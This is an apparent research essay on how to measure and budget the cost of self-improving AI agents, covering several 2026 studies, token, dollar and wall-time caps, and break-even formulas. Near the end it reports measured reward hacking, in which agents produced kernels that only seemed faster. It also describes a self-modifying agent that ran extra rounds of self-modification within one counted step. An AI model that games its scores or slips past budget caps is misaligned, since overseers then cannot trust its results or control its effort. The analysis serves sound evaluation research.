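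The accuracy differences come from few tasks. Converting the accuracies back into counts gives 225 of the 388 tasks solved across the four settings with the note, 217 with Meta-Harness and 207 with the unchanged agent. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, the note beat Meta-Harness by a single task. Zhang, Li and Wang say that other task orders and repeated runs are needed to show how stable the comparisons are. The token differences are much larger, so the study is good evidence that the note used fewer tokens but only weak evidence that it was more accurate.

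Leaving out the tokens used for self-improvement would have reversed one of these comparisons. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, Meta-Harness used 184 million tokens on the tasks themselves, fewer than the note's 214 million. But it also used 578 million tokens on improving itself, compared with 0.3 million for the note.

These figures are in tokens, not dollars. About 98% of the tax for Meta-Harness and EvoSkill was input, and providers charge less for cached input, which they have recently processed and stored. *SelfSearch* lists cached input at a tenth of the normal input price for GPT-5.6 Luna and a fiftieth for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The gap in dollars could be smaller than the gap in tokens if the methods that use more tokens mostly reread the same material.

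### Mostly testing

Zhang, Li and Wang divide the tax into three parts. Verification means running the incumbent or a candidate on tasks the agent has already completed. Exploration means gathering and analysing experience to propose a change, and writing means producing the new code, skill, memory or note. They also trace which tokens went to versions or memories that no later task used.

| Method | Tax, four settings together | Verification | Exploration | Writing | Share with no later use |
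|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBank | 49M | 0% | 50.2% | 49.8% | 63.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 1,649M | 74.8% | 18.0% | 5.6% | 52.8% |
| EvoSkill | 2,103M | 78.1% | 21.6% | 0.2% | 37.9% |
| RRSI | 1,771M | 93.6% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 23.7% |
| Note | 1.2M | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For Meta-Harness, EvoSkill and RRSI, the tax was larger than the cost of the tasks in every setting, ranging from 109% to 393% of that cost. Verification made up most of the tax. On the DeepSeek terminal stream, EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest skill sets it already had, compared with 182 million on the 89 tasks.

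Some of this testing was pointless. At one point in a GPT-6 Luna run, Meta-Harness's incumbent had solved every task in the test set. A candidate needed a strictly higher score to replace it, so none could, but the system still used about 604,000 tokens testing one.

I would be careful, though, about blaming the original methods for all of it.

EvoSkill's original design tests candidates on a fixed set of tasks. The repeated retesting arose when Zhang, Li and Wang adapted it to a stream. Similarly, the strict replacement rule comes from their version of Meta-Harness.

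The last column shows how much a rate would omit if it counted only the versions that went into service. For Meta-Harness, that is more than half the tax. The column doesn't measure waste, because a search has to produce some failures to find a success, and a rejected candidate can still inform the next proposal. Later use also doesn't prove that an update helped.

Testing may also cost more as an agent improves. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses how many test runs are needed to distinguish a real improvement from a decline when an agent's expected reward is $u$ below the maximum. In the worst case, the expected number grows at least in proportion to $1/u$. Going from 90% to 95% of the maximum reward halves $u$ and so doubles this lower bound. A system with a constant testing budget would therefore become less able to recognise its own improvements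 as it approached a perfect score.

### Negative ratios for good and bad results

The table below shows the extra points divided by the extra tokens for five results, with the unchanged agent as the baseline. This seems a natural way to summarise the study.

| Setting | Method | Change in score | Change in total tokens | Points per extra 100M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, terminal | Note | +9.0 | +29.1M | 31 |
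| DeepSeek, terminal | Meta-Harness | +7.8 | +577.0M | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek, repository | Note | +4.8 | +4.6M | 103 |
| Luna, repository | Note | +2.9 | −22.6M | −13 |
| Luna, terminal | RRSI | −4.5 | +375.4M | −1.2 |

The ratio works for the first two rows, where both methods gained points and used more tokens. The note gained about 23 times as many points per extra token.

The ratio fails in the last two cases, as it did with SICA. With GPT-6 Luna on the repository stream, the note improved the score and saved tokens, because the agent needed fewer to do the tasks. On the terminal stream, RRSI lowered the score and added almost five times the unchanged agent's total token use. Both ratios are negative, and ranking them from highest to lowest would put RRSI first.

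The size of the ratio is misleading even among versions that perform better and use fewer tokens. If the note had saved 113 million tokens instead of 22.6 million, the result would have been better, but the ratio would have been closer to zero, at about −2.6 instead of −13.

The 103 in the third row has a different problem. The note and the unchanged agent used almost the same number of tokens, so the denominator is close to zero. The ratio would have been about 50 if the note's total had been 1% higher, and about −1,700 if it had been 1% lower. Ordinary variation between runs could easily change the total by that much.

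Losses are common enough to matter in practice. *AgentStream* (2026) tested five self-improving methods with three task orderings, or 15 combinations per model. With GPT-5.4, only four of the 15 scored higher than the unchanged agent, compared with 14 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 for Claude Opus 4.7.

The simplest remedy is to report the change in score and the change in cost separately. Someone who needs a single number can subtract cost from score instead of dividing, as in the cost-adjusted utility $s - \lambda x$. If 100 million tokens are worth one point, the note on the DeepSeek terminal stream gets +8.7 and Meta-Harness gets +2.0. With Luna, the note on the repository stream gets +3.1 and RRSI on the terminal stream gets −8.3. A version that scores higher and uses fewer tokens always gets a positive number, however many tokens the user counts as worth one point, but the order of the other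 versions can depend on that choice.

### How many uses repay a search

If a search costs $C$ and the running cost per task falls from $x_{\text{old}}$ to $x_{\text{new}}$, the number of uses needed to break even is

$$N^* = \frac{C}{x_{\text{old}} - x_{\text{new}}}$$

If the new version costs more to run, savings will never repay the search. It may still be worthwhile if the new version succeeds more often. With $p$ for the chance of success and $v$ for the value of one success in dollars, the formula becomes

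$$N^* = \frac{C}{(x_{\text{old}} - x_{\text{new}}) + v\,(p_{\text{new}} - p_{\text{old}})}$$

Gong and colleagues calculate the first version for their skills and get between 5 and 682 uses, with a median of 45. Both extremes come from tasks in which the agent repairs a broken software build. In one, a search that cost $2.27 cut the cost of a run from $1.61 to $1.10. In the other, a search that cost $13.73 saved only about two cents a run, and the cost of a run varied so much that the saving could easily be due to chance.

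The figure of 682 also excludes the main benefit, a rise in the success rate on that task from 0% to 42%. The search pays for itself after about 32 runs if a successful repair is worth $1, and after four if it is worth $10.

Amortisation means spreading a one-time cost over its later uses. *Skill∞* amortises the tokens used to improve its procedure for optimising skills. The improvement took 97.65 million input tokens. Spreading them over 83 skills adds 1.18 million per skill, or 13.5%, to the 8.74 million that each skill's own optimisation takes. The pass rate was 60.7% with the improved procedure and 55.9% with the original.

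The number of uses strongly affects the rate. A gain of 4.8 points for 1.18 million extra tokens per skill is about 4 points per million tokens. If a user optimised only eleven skills with the same procedure and got the same gain, the rate would be about 0.5 points per million.

The gain is harder to interpret because the experiment didn't test what the original procedure could achieve if the 97.65 million tokens were used for longer searches. Longer searches can help. On a selected group of tasks, the pass rate rose from 47.5% with one candidate per skill to 82.5% with up to eight. However, that group contained only tasks on which the default search had already worked well, and an extra 13.5% would add only about half a candidate to the default limit of four. The improved procedure may well be the better use of the tokens, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

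Amortisation also assumes that later uses resemble those the search prepared for. Hajimiri and colleagues point out that it fails when an agent rarely returns to a website, when the site changes, or when the agent moves to a new kind of task.

Short task streams cause the opposite problem, because they end before an update can help with enough tasks to justify the resources spent on it. In the repository stream of the RSI Tax study, most methods could update after tasks 4, 8 and 12 of each chain of 15. An update after task 12 could help with only three more tasks before the agent lost it. On the terminal stream, the last opportunity to update came after task 88 of 89.

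On the DeepSeek terminal stream, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the note, not counting the tax. If it stopped updating at the end of the stream and kept that advantage, a rough extrapolation suggests its total would fall below the note's after about 1,700 tasks. The final harness might save more or less than the average over the stream. But if Meta-Harness kept improving itself at the same pace, it would use 6.5 million tokens per task on updates to save 0.34 million, so no stream would be long enough unless it used fewer tokens on updates as the stream went on.

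### Letting a model judge candidates before testing them

Testing dominates the cost, so the obvious way to save money is to test less. Fu and colleagues' tree-search method, SIFT, does this by having a language model read the code of two candidate agents and pick the one more likely to perform well. The comparison uses no benchmark tasks or results. In their runs, writing a modification cost about 12 cents, one comparison cost 4.4 cents, and a test on 50 Polyglot tasks cost $6. Each new version goes through at most ten comparisons, which cost up to 44 cents in total, less than a tenth of the cost of the test.

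To turn the comparisons into a ranking, SIFT uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every version $i$ a strength $\theta_i$ such that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}$$

A version of strength 3 should win three out of four comparisons with a version of strength 1. SIFT combines the ranks from these comparisons with test scores to decide which version to modify next and which to test first. Until a version is tested, it uses its parent's score so that the search can continue.

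With o3-mini as the coding model and GPT-5.4 as the judge, SIFT reached 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark, and three more runs ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 30.7% from the same starting agent. The judge accounts for only part of SIFT's advantage, since SIFT reached 29.8% without one and most of the time saved came from writing and testing versions in parallel. The two systems also used different models to write the modifications.

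The cost of the 35.1% result is uncertain. Fu and colleagues give it as under $150 for up to 30 steps in their text, but as $86.80 for 20 steps in their summary of resource use. The gain of 20.9 points is about 139 points per $1,000 using the first figure and 241 using the second. In an earlier abstract, they report an improvement of over 11% on part of SWE-bench Verified for $25.

The main risk of cheaper testing is that the judge ranks a good version low and the search neglects it, a mistake that only a full test would reveal. To check for this on Terminal-Bench, Fu and colleagues fully tested 20 candidates from each search. The correlation between the judge's ranking and the real scores was 0.72 for GPT-5.4 and 0.71 for the weaker GPT-5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Among the five candidates it ranked highest, however, GPT-5 put only half of the pairs in the right order, no better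 than chance, while GPT-5.4 got all of them right. A cheap judge may therefore be good enough to discard weak candidates but not to choose the best one.

The correlation also depended on the judge's input. On Polyglot, it was 0.68 when the judge was given complete files and 0.40 when it was given only the list of changes. The judge also tended to favour cautious changes over ones that added new mechanisms, which could steer a search away from unusual ideas that work.

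Test scores can also mislead, and in one case the judge picked the better version. In the Terminal-Bench search, the highest-scoring version solved 19 of 50 tasks, and the judge's preferred version solved 18. Over three runs of the full benchmark, the highest-scoring version averaged 28.1%, slightly below the original agent's 29.2%, while the judge's preferred version averaged 36.7%. The judge's review of the code had found that the highest-scoring version's main addition, a self-checking step, was switched off by default. This was a single search, but it suggests that 50 tasks run once may be too few to choose between close candidates, however much the test costs.

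## What budgets in dollars, tokens and wall time hold constant

A fixed budget is meant to stop one version from winning simply by using more than another, but it limits only the resource it is measured in. Two agents that each spend $5 may use very different numbers of tokens, and two that each work for an hour may cost very different amounts. The choice of unit matters more for self-improving systems than for ordinary ones, because a search that tries hundreds of changes is likely to keep some that help only by using more of a resource the budget doesn't count.

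### Dollars

A dollar budget holds spending constant. AIDE², for example, uses a fixed dollar budget per task. Such a budget measures input tokens, output tokens, processor time and the use of different models in one unit, which buyers also use to make decisions. But the amount of computation a dollar buys depends on the date, provider, model and discounts, which the budget doesn't hold constant.

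Suppose a method solves a task on 20% of independent attempts, and a checker can recognise a correct result. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and costs $c$, a budget $B$ that pays for a whole number of attempts gives at least one success with probability

$$P = 1-(1-p)^{B/c}$$

At $1 per attempt, a $5 budget buys five attempts, and the method solves 67% of tasks. If the provider halves its price, the same $5 buys ten attempts, and the success rate rises to 89% with no change to the method. To get the same result at the old price, the developer would have had to raise the success rate of a single attempt from 20% to 36%. If the price cut came in the middle of a $1,000 search that found nothing useful, the search would appear to have gained 22 percentage points per $1,000.

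Real price changes are harder to interpret, because list prices are only part of the change. *Claude Opus 5.5*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in September 2026, gives prices of $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20% below those of its predecessor, Opus 5. But Anthropic estimates that typical work costs 40% less. The same money buys 25% more tokens at list prices but, by that estimate, about 67% more work. In the example above, the budget for five attempts with Opus 5 would buy six full attempts based on list prices (a success rate of 74%) or eight based on Anthropic's estimate (83%), even if the new model were no better at the task.

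The two percentages differ for two reasons. Opus 5.5 uses fewer tokens per task, according to Anthropic, and the price of cached input fell by 60% to $0.20 per million tokens. Cached input makes up most of what a coding agent reads. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) breaks down the tokens and the spending of a coding agent that runs on the model Kimi K3, at low and at maximum thinking effort:

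| | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 3–7% | 90–94% | 2.5–3.6% |
| Share of dollars | 12–20% | 27–38% | 50–54% |

Ignoring any fee for storing text in the cache, the new Opus prices alone would cut the bill for this mix of tokens by 31% to 35%. Using 8% to 13% fewer tokens per task would account for the rest of the 40% cut. This is only a plausibility check, since agents on Opus may use a different mix, and the 40% is the seller's own estimate.

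The table also shows that the Kimi agent's bill would have been 3.4 to 4.4 times as high for the same tokens if it had paid the full input price for everything it read. A rewrite that keeps the beginning of every prompt unchanged, so that the provider can reuse its stored copy, may therefore save a lot of money without changing how the agent works on a task. The saving to the user is real, but it depends on one provider's discount and could disappear if the agent moved to another provider.

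### How fast prices are falling

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, found that from April 2023 to March 2025 the price per token of models that reached a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. For models that matched GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell by a factor of 40 a year.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated the cost of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying its token prices by the number of tokens it used. For models that offered the best value at their level of performance, this cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

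The most recent estimate, from Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), is much lower. Zhu combined about 21,000 posted prices with a capability scale he fitted to benchmark scores. He estimates that the price per token at a given capability fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 59%. He also reports Emberson and Roodman's estimate that the cost of completing a task had fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023.

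| Estimate | What it follows | Cost after one year of what cost $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Price per token at a given score | 0.1 to 11 cents |
| Emberson and Roodman | Cost of completing a task | About 8 cents |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a benchmark run at a given score | 10 to 20 cents |
| Zhu, quality-adjusted | Price per token at a given capability, across the market | About 60 cents |
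| Zhu, same models | Posted price of each model over time | About 93 cents |

One reason for the spread is that the cost of a task is the price per token multiplied by the number of tokens, and newer models often reason at length before they answer. If the price per token falls to a quarter while the token count triples, the task becomes only 25% cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues give this as one reason their figures are lower than Epoch AI's.

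It can't explain why Zhu's decline per token is so much slower than Emberson and Roodman's decline per task. The main reason for that gap is probably that they count different models. Emberson and Roodman follow the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, while Zhu's index covers the whole market, including models that cost more than others at the same level. The periods also differ, and the first half of 2026 seems to have been unusual, since Zhu's index did not fall from January to July. Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task and could not establish a decline. But his token counts came from a single measurement in mid-2026 and covered only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier, so his result doesn't contradict theirs.

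Which row of the table applies depends on what the system may change. If its model stays fixed, the last row applies, and its costs hardly change over a search of a few weeks unless the provider cuts that model's price. If the system or its developers may switch to a newer model, costs can fall much further all at once. Half of the decline in Zhu's index came in two months, February and September 2025, when new models arrived. Researchers who compare generations from before and after such a month could credit the harness with a gain that came from lower market prices.

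Although old capabilities are getting cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running the most capable models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, performance improved about half as fast once they held the cost of running the test constant. Spending explained much less of the improvement on competition mathematics and SWE-bench Verified.

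The usual way to remove the effect of price changes is to apply one dated price list to every generation, as economists do when they express output in constant prices. This requires only the token counts, separated into fresh input, cached input and output. It can't show what an earlier version would have done with the longer runs that the new prices allow, so someone has to run that version again to find out.

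### Tokens

A token budget does not depend on the date of the prices used. It fixes the amount of text that a model reads and writes, so it works well for comparing two harnesses that use the same model in the same way. Tokens from different models, or from the same model used differently, are not all equivalent.

Each family of models has its own tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted by the investor Tunguz, found that one new Anthropic tokenizer turned the same text into 1.46 times as many tokens. Under a fixed token budget, an agent that switched to a model with that tokenizer could read and write about a third less text than before, and its score might fall for that reason alone.

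Input and output tokens also differ in price and in the work they require. Suppose one harness reads 400,000 tokens and writes 10,000, while another reads 100,000 and writes 100,000. The second uses less than half as many tokens, but at Opus 5.5's list prices without caching, it costs $2.40 and the first costs $1.80. The second would be cheaper only if an output token cost less than about 3.3 times as much as an input token. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (2026) proves that, for some pairs of tasks, which one costs less depends on the ratio of input price to output price.

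Some evaluators cap only output tokens. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a test on unsolved math problems in which each run may produce up to a million output tokens. Such a cap limits how long a model can reason but not how much it reads, so a harness could gain by searching more documents or by repeating long instructions in every call.

The biggest loophole in a token cap is model size. A token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model, and usually costs more, but the cap counts them equally. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* compares late-2025 models on one collection of tests. Claude Opus 4.5 used 48 million tokens and GPT-5.1 used 81 million, but the tests cost $1,498 with Claude and $859 with GPT-5.1. A system that can choose its own model could therefore improve its score under a token cap just by choosing the most expensive one. Under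 a dollar cap, the same switch would leave it with fewer tokens, and would raise its score only if the new model's better performance outweighed that loss.

### Wall time

Wall time is the time on the clock from start to finish. A limit on it equalises how long the user waits, which may be what the user cares about, for example when a website is down. But wall time is a very poor measure of how much work was done.

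If each attempt by the method that succeeds on 20% of attempts lasts an hour, one copy makes five attempts in five hours and solves 67% of tasks. Two copies running in parallel make ten attempts in the same time and solve 89%, at twice the cost. A system that can edit its own harness could find this change in an afternoon, since running attempts in parallel takes only a few lines of code.

Faster service has the same effect. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Opus 5.5 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price. If waiting for the model takes up all the time, fast mode turns five attempts into twelve, which raises the success rate within five hours to 93% and costs 4.8 times as much. Under a dollar cap, fast mode would leave enough money for only two full attempts, and the success rate would fall to 36%. A search could therefore accept this change under one budget and reject it under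 the other.

Wall time also depends on factors outside the developers' control, such as how busy the provider is or how long a job waits in a queue. Two runs of the same agent on different days can therefore do different amounts of work within the same time limit. Some evaluators try to exclude delays by counting only working time, which helps if they also report which delays they excluded.

### Processor hours and the Huxley-Gödel Machine

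Unlike wall time, processor hours account for parallel computing, because ten processors running for one hour count the same as one processor running for ten. This unit suits systems that retrain a model on hardware the researchers control. It ignores differences between processors, so a newer chip can produce a gain unrelated to the method. It also leaves out any computation on machines whose hours aren't recorded.

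An example is the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a self-modifying coding agent that starts from almost the same simple agent as the Darwin Gödel Machine but searches differently. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that a version's own score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. For each version $a$, their system therefore pools the test results of that version and everything descended from it, a group they call a clade:

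$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{successes in the clade of } a}{\text{successes} + \text{failures in the clade of } a}$$

It tends to choose parents for which this estimate is high, with some randomness so that versions with few results also get a chance. Wang and colleagues measured how well different estimates correlated with the best score among a version's descendants, leaving out the results most closely tied to that score. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the correlation was 0.78 for the pooled estimate and 0.29 for the Darwin Gödel Machine's when they gave more weight to versions with more results. With equal weights, the correlations were much closer, at 0.51 and 0.41.

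The Darwin Gödel Machine runs every new version on a batch of tasks immediately. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses at each step whether to write another version or run an existing one on one more task. It writes a new version when the number of versions is at most $N^{0.6}$, where $N$ is the number of task runs so far. After 800 runs, this allows about 55 versions with fewer than 15 runs each on average, so the system doesn't run 60 tests on a weak version before dropping it.

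Wang and colleagues gave the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA 800 task runs each:

| System | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On SWE-bench, the Huxley-Gödel Machine scored higher with 2.38 times fewer CPU-hours. Its 3.4-point lead in accuracy amounts to only two of the 60 tasks. The difference in CPU-hours is much larger, but most readers will misunderstand what it measures.

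The CPU-hours measure time on the processors that run the agents' code. In the SWE-bench runs, GPT-5 wrote the modifications and GPT-5 mini did the tasks, both on OpenAI's hardware, so the CPU-hours exclude the models' own computation. Wang and colleagues report only a combined cost of about $5,000 for the experiments with all three systems. That total doesn't show whether the Huxley-Gödel Machine cost less than the other two, let alone 2.38 times less.

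The hours are also allocated hours, which include time when a processor is reserved but idle. Suppose four processors each run one test, and the tests take one, one, one and five hours. If the system waits for the whole batch, it uses 20 allocated processor-hours for eight hours of work. The Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job as soon as any processor is free, which Wang and colleagues expected to reduce its allocated hours. All of their experiments used this scheduling, so they don't show how much of the saving came from it and how much came from the new way of choosing versions. The Darwin Gödel Machine might close part of the gap with better scheduling alone.

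### Numbers of candidates or tests

The last common unit of budget is a count, such as the 800 task runs. Researchers often cap the number of candidates, generations or tests because these are easy to count and don't depend on prices or hardware. Such a cap gives each search the same number of chances to get lucky, but doesn't limit the effort that goes into each one. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the cap covered runs on tasks but not the GPT-5 calls that wrote new versions. In Xie and colleagues' comparison, one method used more than three times as many tokens as another over the same number of generations.

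A self-modifying system can change what counts as one candidate. Wang and colleagues found that one version produced by the Huxley-Gödel Machine carried out several rounds of self-modification within a single modification step, which would still count as one step under a cap on candidates. Defining a candidate in advance doesn't help much if the system may rewrite the procedure that the definition refers to, so a cap on candidates needs a second cap on tokens or dollars per candidate.

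### Two caps at once

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) caps both dollars and wall time. The benchmark contains 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when the model succeeds, has spent $300 or has worked for 72 hours.

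GPT-6 Astra, in a pre-release version, solved two of the 68, and the other four models solved none. The two solutions cost $218 and $247 and took 15 and 16 hours. All of Astra's other attempts ran out of money. At about $15 an hour, $300 lasts roughly 20 hours, so the time limit had no effect on Astra. The time limit would stop only a model that spent less than $4.17 an hour. Under the same two caps, one model can therefore run out of money and another out of time, so evaluators should report which limit ended each attempt.

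The score also depends on the cap. With a $200 limit, both solutions would have come too late and Astra would have scored zero, like the others. Some attempts accidentally spent more than $300, which shows what happens above that limit. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Adamczewski and Bloom metered it at those of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that reached the nominal limit had actually cost $545 to $572.

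Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the cost of every attempt from its token counts and dropped a third solution, which had cost $405. The same run therefore gives two solutions at $300 and three at about $550. The correction is incomplete because Astra could check its remaining budget while it worked. When it had actually spent $300, the tool showed about $160 spent and $140 left. With the right figure, Astra might have worked differently, for instance by submitting an unfinished idea sooner.

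Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the conjectures at a total cost of over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved conjecture. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solved conjecture.

| Conjecture | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
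| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved the two conjectures from the benchmark run every time. Whenever it solved one of the other three, that single attempt needed more than $300. Extra money can buy more attempts or longer ones, and here the longer attempts seem to have mattered. The formula for independent attempts would be misleading here, because it assumes that $3,000 can only be spent on ten $300 attempts. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that the five solutions are not a benchmark score, since the budgets, settings and number of attempts all varied.

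Problems that models fail to solve under the cap may still be within reach of AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the page that tracks the benchmark, listed 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's release of over 700 proofs. According to the page, the benchmark calculates each model's spending at its standard API prices. As prices fall, later models will get more computation for their $300, so the trend in scores will reflect both better mathematical ability and cheaper tokens.

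### Separate meters for API cost and GPU-hours

A single cap in dollars does not show how a system split its spending between training models and calling them. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each its own budget. Ten AI agents each tried to turn the same base model, which had not been trained for chat, into a useful assistant. Each agent had $300 of API credit for its own thinking and 1,000 GPU-hours for training (a GPU is the type of processor that trains most language models), and the experiment lasted 144 hours.

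Under separate caps, an agent that thinks a lot and trains little can't exchange its spare GPU-hours for API credit, as a research team with a single budget could. But separate caps let readers see what each agent used and apply their own prices. At a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, a full training allowance would be worth $2,000, and the choice of GPU price would largely decide which agent looked cheapest.

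The ten agents had equal budgets but used different amounts of them. Together, they used 6,905 of their 10,000 GPU-hours and $1,050 of their $3,000 of credit. Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 GPU-hours. In blind comparisons of answers, people still rated its assistant above those trained by Muse Spark 1.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which had each used about 1,000 GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues conclude that budget use did not predict results. Dividing by the allowance would treat these three agents as if they had used about the same resources, although Gemini 3.8 Flash used about one-fiftieth as many GPU-hours as each of the other two.

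The time limit interfered with the GPU-hour limit. All ten agents shared a cluster of 64 GPUs, which can supply at most 9,216 GPU-hours in 144 hours. Their allowances totalled 10,000, so they could not all have used their full share. Agents had to queue, and how much one could train at a given moment depended on what the others were doing. Two agents joined 48 and 53 hours late with full allowances of credit and GPU-hours, but apparently with about a third less time. Huang and colleagues defend the shared cluster as realistic because human researchers queue too. But two generations of one system would be better compared on reserved hardware, or by alternating their runs so that both face the same delays.

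### What a report should fix and publish

Before the first generation runs, developers should choose one price list and one exact model version, and keep both until the comparison is over. Product names aren't enough, because a provider can change the model behind a name or the price of a mode. If the provider withdraws the model during the comparison, the cleanest solution is to retest the incumbent on the replacement. Otherwise, the next candidate gets credit for any gain that comes from the new model.

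The report should give the date of the price list and the number of fresh input, cached input and output tokens for each model, including the calls used to write and judge new versions, so that readers can recalculate the comparison at later prices. It should also give the type and number of processors, how many attempts ran at once, and whether the provider's fast mode was on. It should include both wall time and total processor time, because when two systems differ much more on one than on the other, the cause is often parallel work or idle machines.

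A comparison should state its stopping rule, because an attempt can end when the agent succeeds, reaches a cap or decides it has finished, or when the evaluators see no further progress. Two generations that stop under different rules have not had the same budget, even if both had the same cap.

The report should also state whether the system could see its budget, in what unit, and whether the figure it saw was accurate. A generation that has learned to track its budget and submit an answer before it runs out could beat its ancestor for this reason alone. This would be a real improvement for users who set budgets, but it would disappear in a test where the system couldn't see its budget.

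## A fixed-budget run step by step, and how much of its gain is selection

Every version of AIDE² has the same dollar budget on each task, so a later version can't score higher just by spending more. But luck can still raise its score, because a system that tests 99 versions and keeps the best will tend to keep a lucky one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* gives enough detail to estimate how large this effect might be. Five researchers at Weco AI, which builds AIDE², wrote the paper, and the human-engineered agent in their comparisons is also a Weco product.

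### One agent improves code, another rewrites the agent

AIDE² has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, a research agent receives a working program and a number to improve, such as a script that trains a classifier and the classifier's accuracy. The agent edits the program, runs it, looks at the result and repeats. When it has used up a dollar budget, which covers its tokens and the cost of running its code, it stops and submits one of the solutions it has found.

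While it works, the agent sees only a public score. Each solution it submits gets a score on private data, and the agent's grade is the average of these private scores over all tasks, with several attempts at each. The tasks involve training machine-learning models, finding heuristics for programming-contest problems, and improving the harnesses of other agents.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the incumbent's code. The new version replaces the incumbent if its grade is higher, however small the difference. The inner agents ran on the cheap Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7, because writing a proposal costs much less than testing it. Weco's production agent was the outer agent throughout the run, so the improver itself did not change. A separate experiment with a discovered agent in that role was inconclusive.

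Hiding the private data from the inner agent mattered, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that lost had beaten the incumbent on the public score, and a loop that relied on that score would have accepted them. But the outer loop selects versions by their private grades, so the private tasks don't count as held-out.

### Seven accepted rewrites in eight days

The run began with a stripped-down version of AIDE, an older Weco agent for machine-learning competitions. In eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals. Seven of them (numbers 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85) replaced the incumbent, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which human engineers developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two further runs accepted two and four rewrites. Weco does not report the total cost of a run, so the gain per dollar can't be calculated.

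Weco then tested four agents on benchmarks not used in the search. ALE-Bench consists of programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench of machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench of machine-learning research projects. On WeatherBench 2, the agents had to improve the core of a physics-based weather model, a task unlike any used for selection.

| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
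|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0 ± 0.9 |
| After proposal 47 | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7 ± 1.2 |
| After proposal 85 (final) | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9 ± 1.1 |
| Weco's production agent | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

Each error is one standard error. If the errors are independent, the final agent beats the original by about seven standard errors on ALE-Bench, by more than three on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, and by 2.6 on WeatherBench 2, which had only one task and three runs per agent. Its lead over the production agent is clear only on ALE-Bench. On MLE-Bench the lead is about one standard error, and on FML-Bench the two are nearly tied.

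Weco also measured reward hacking, in which an agent raises its measured score without achieving the real goal. The agents had to speed up kernels (small programs that run on GPUs) and could see only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. Weco then put the kernels into real training programs and counted a kernel as a hack if it had seemed more than 2% faster in isolation but then crashed or lost over half of its speedup. The hacking rate fell from 55% of 38 cases with the original agent to 39% after proposal 47 and 32% with the final agent. The production agent's rate was 39%.

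Reward hacking fell from 21 cases to 12, which is encouraging because the search never measured it. The reason may be that the final agent's prompts for writing code include a standing reminder that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are preferable. Weco did not test which of the rewrites reduced the hacking.

### What a dollar cap rewards

The original agent puts the code and output of every earlier attempt into each new prompt, so its prompts grow throughout a run. The final agent uses a short summary instead. By the end of a run, its prompts were about 7 times shorter than the original agent's on MLE-Bench, over 40 times shorter on WeatherBench 2, and about 50 times shorter on ALE-Bench and FML-Bench.

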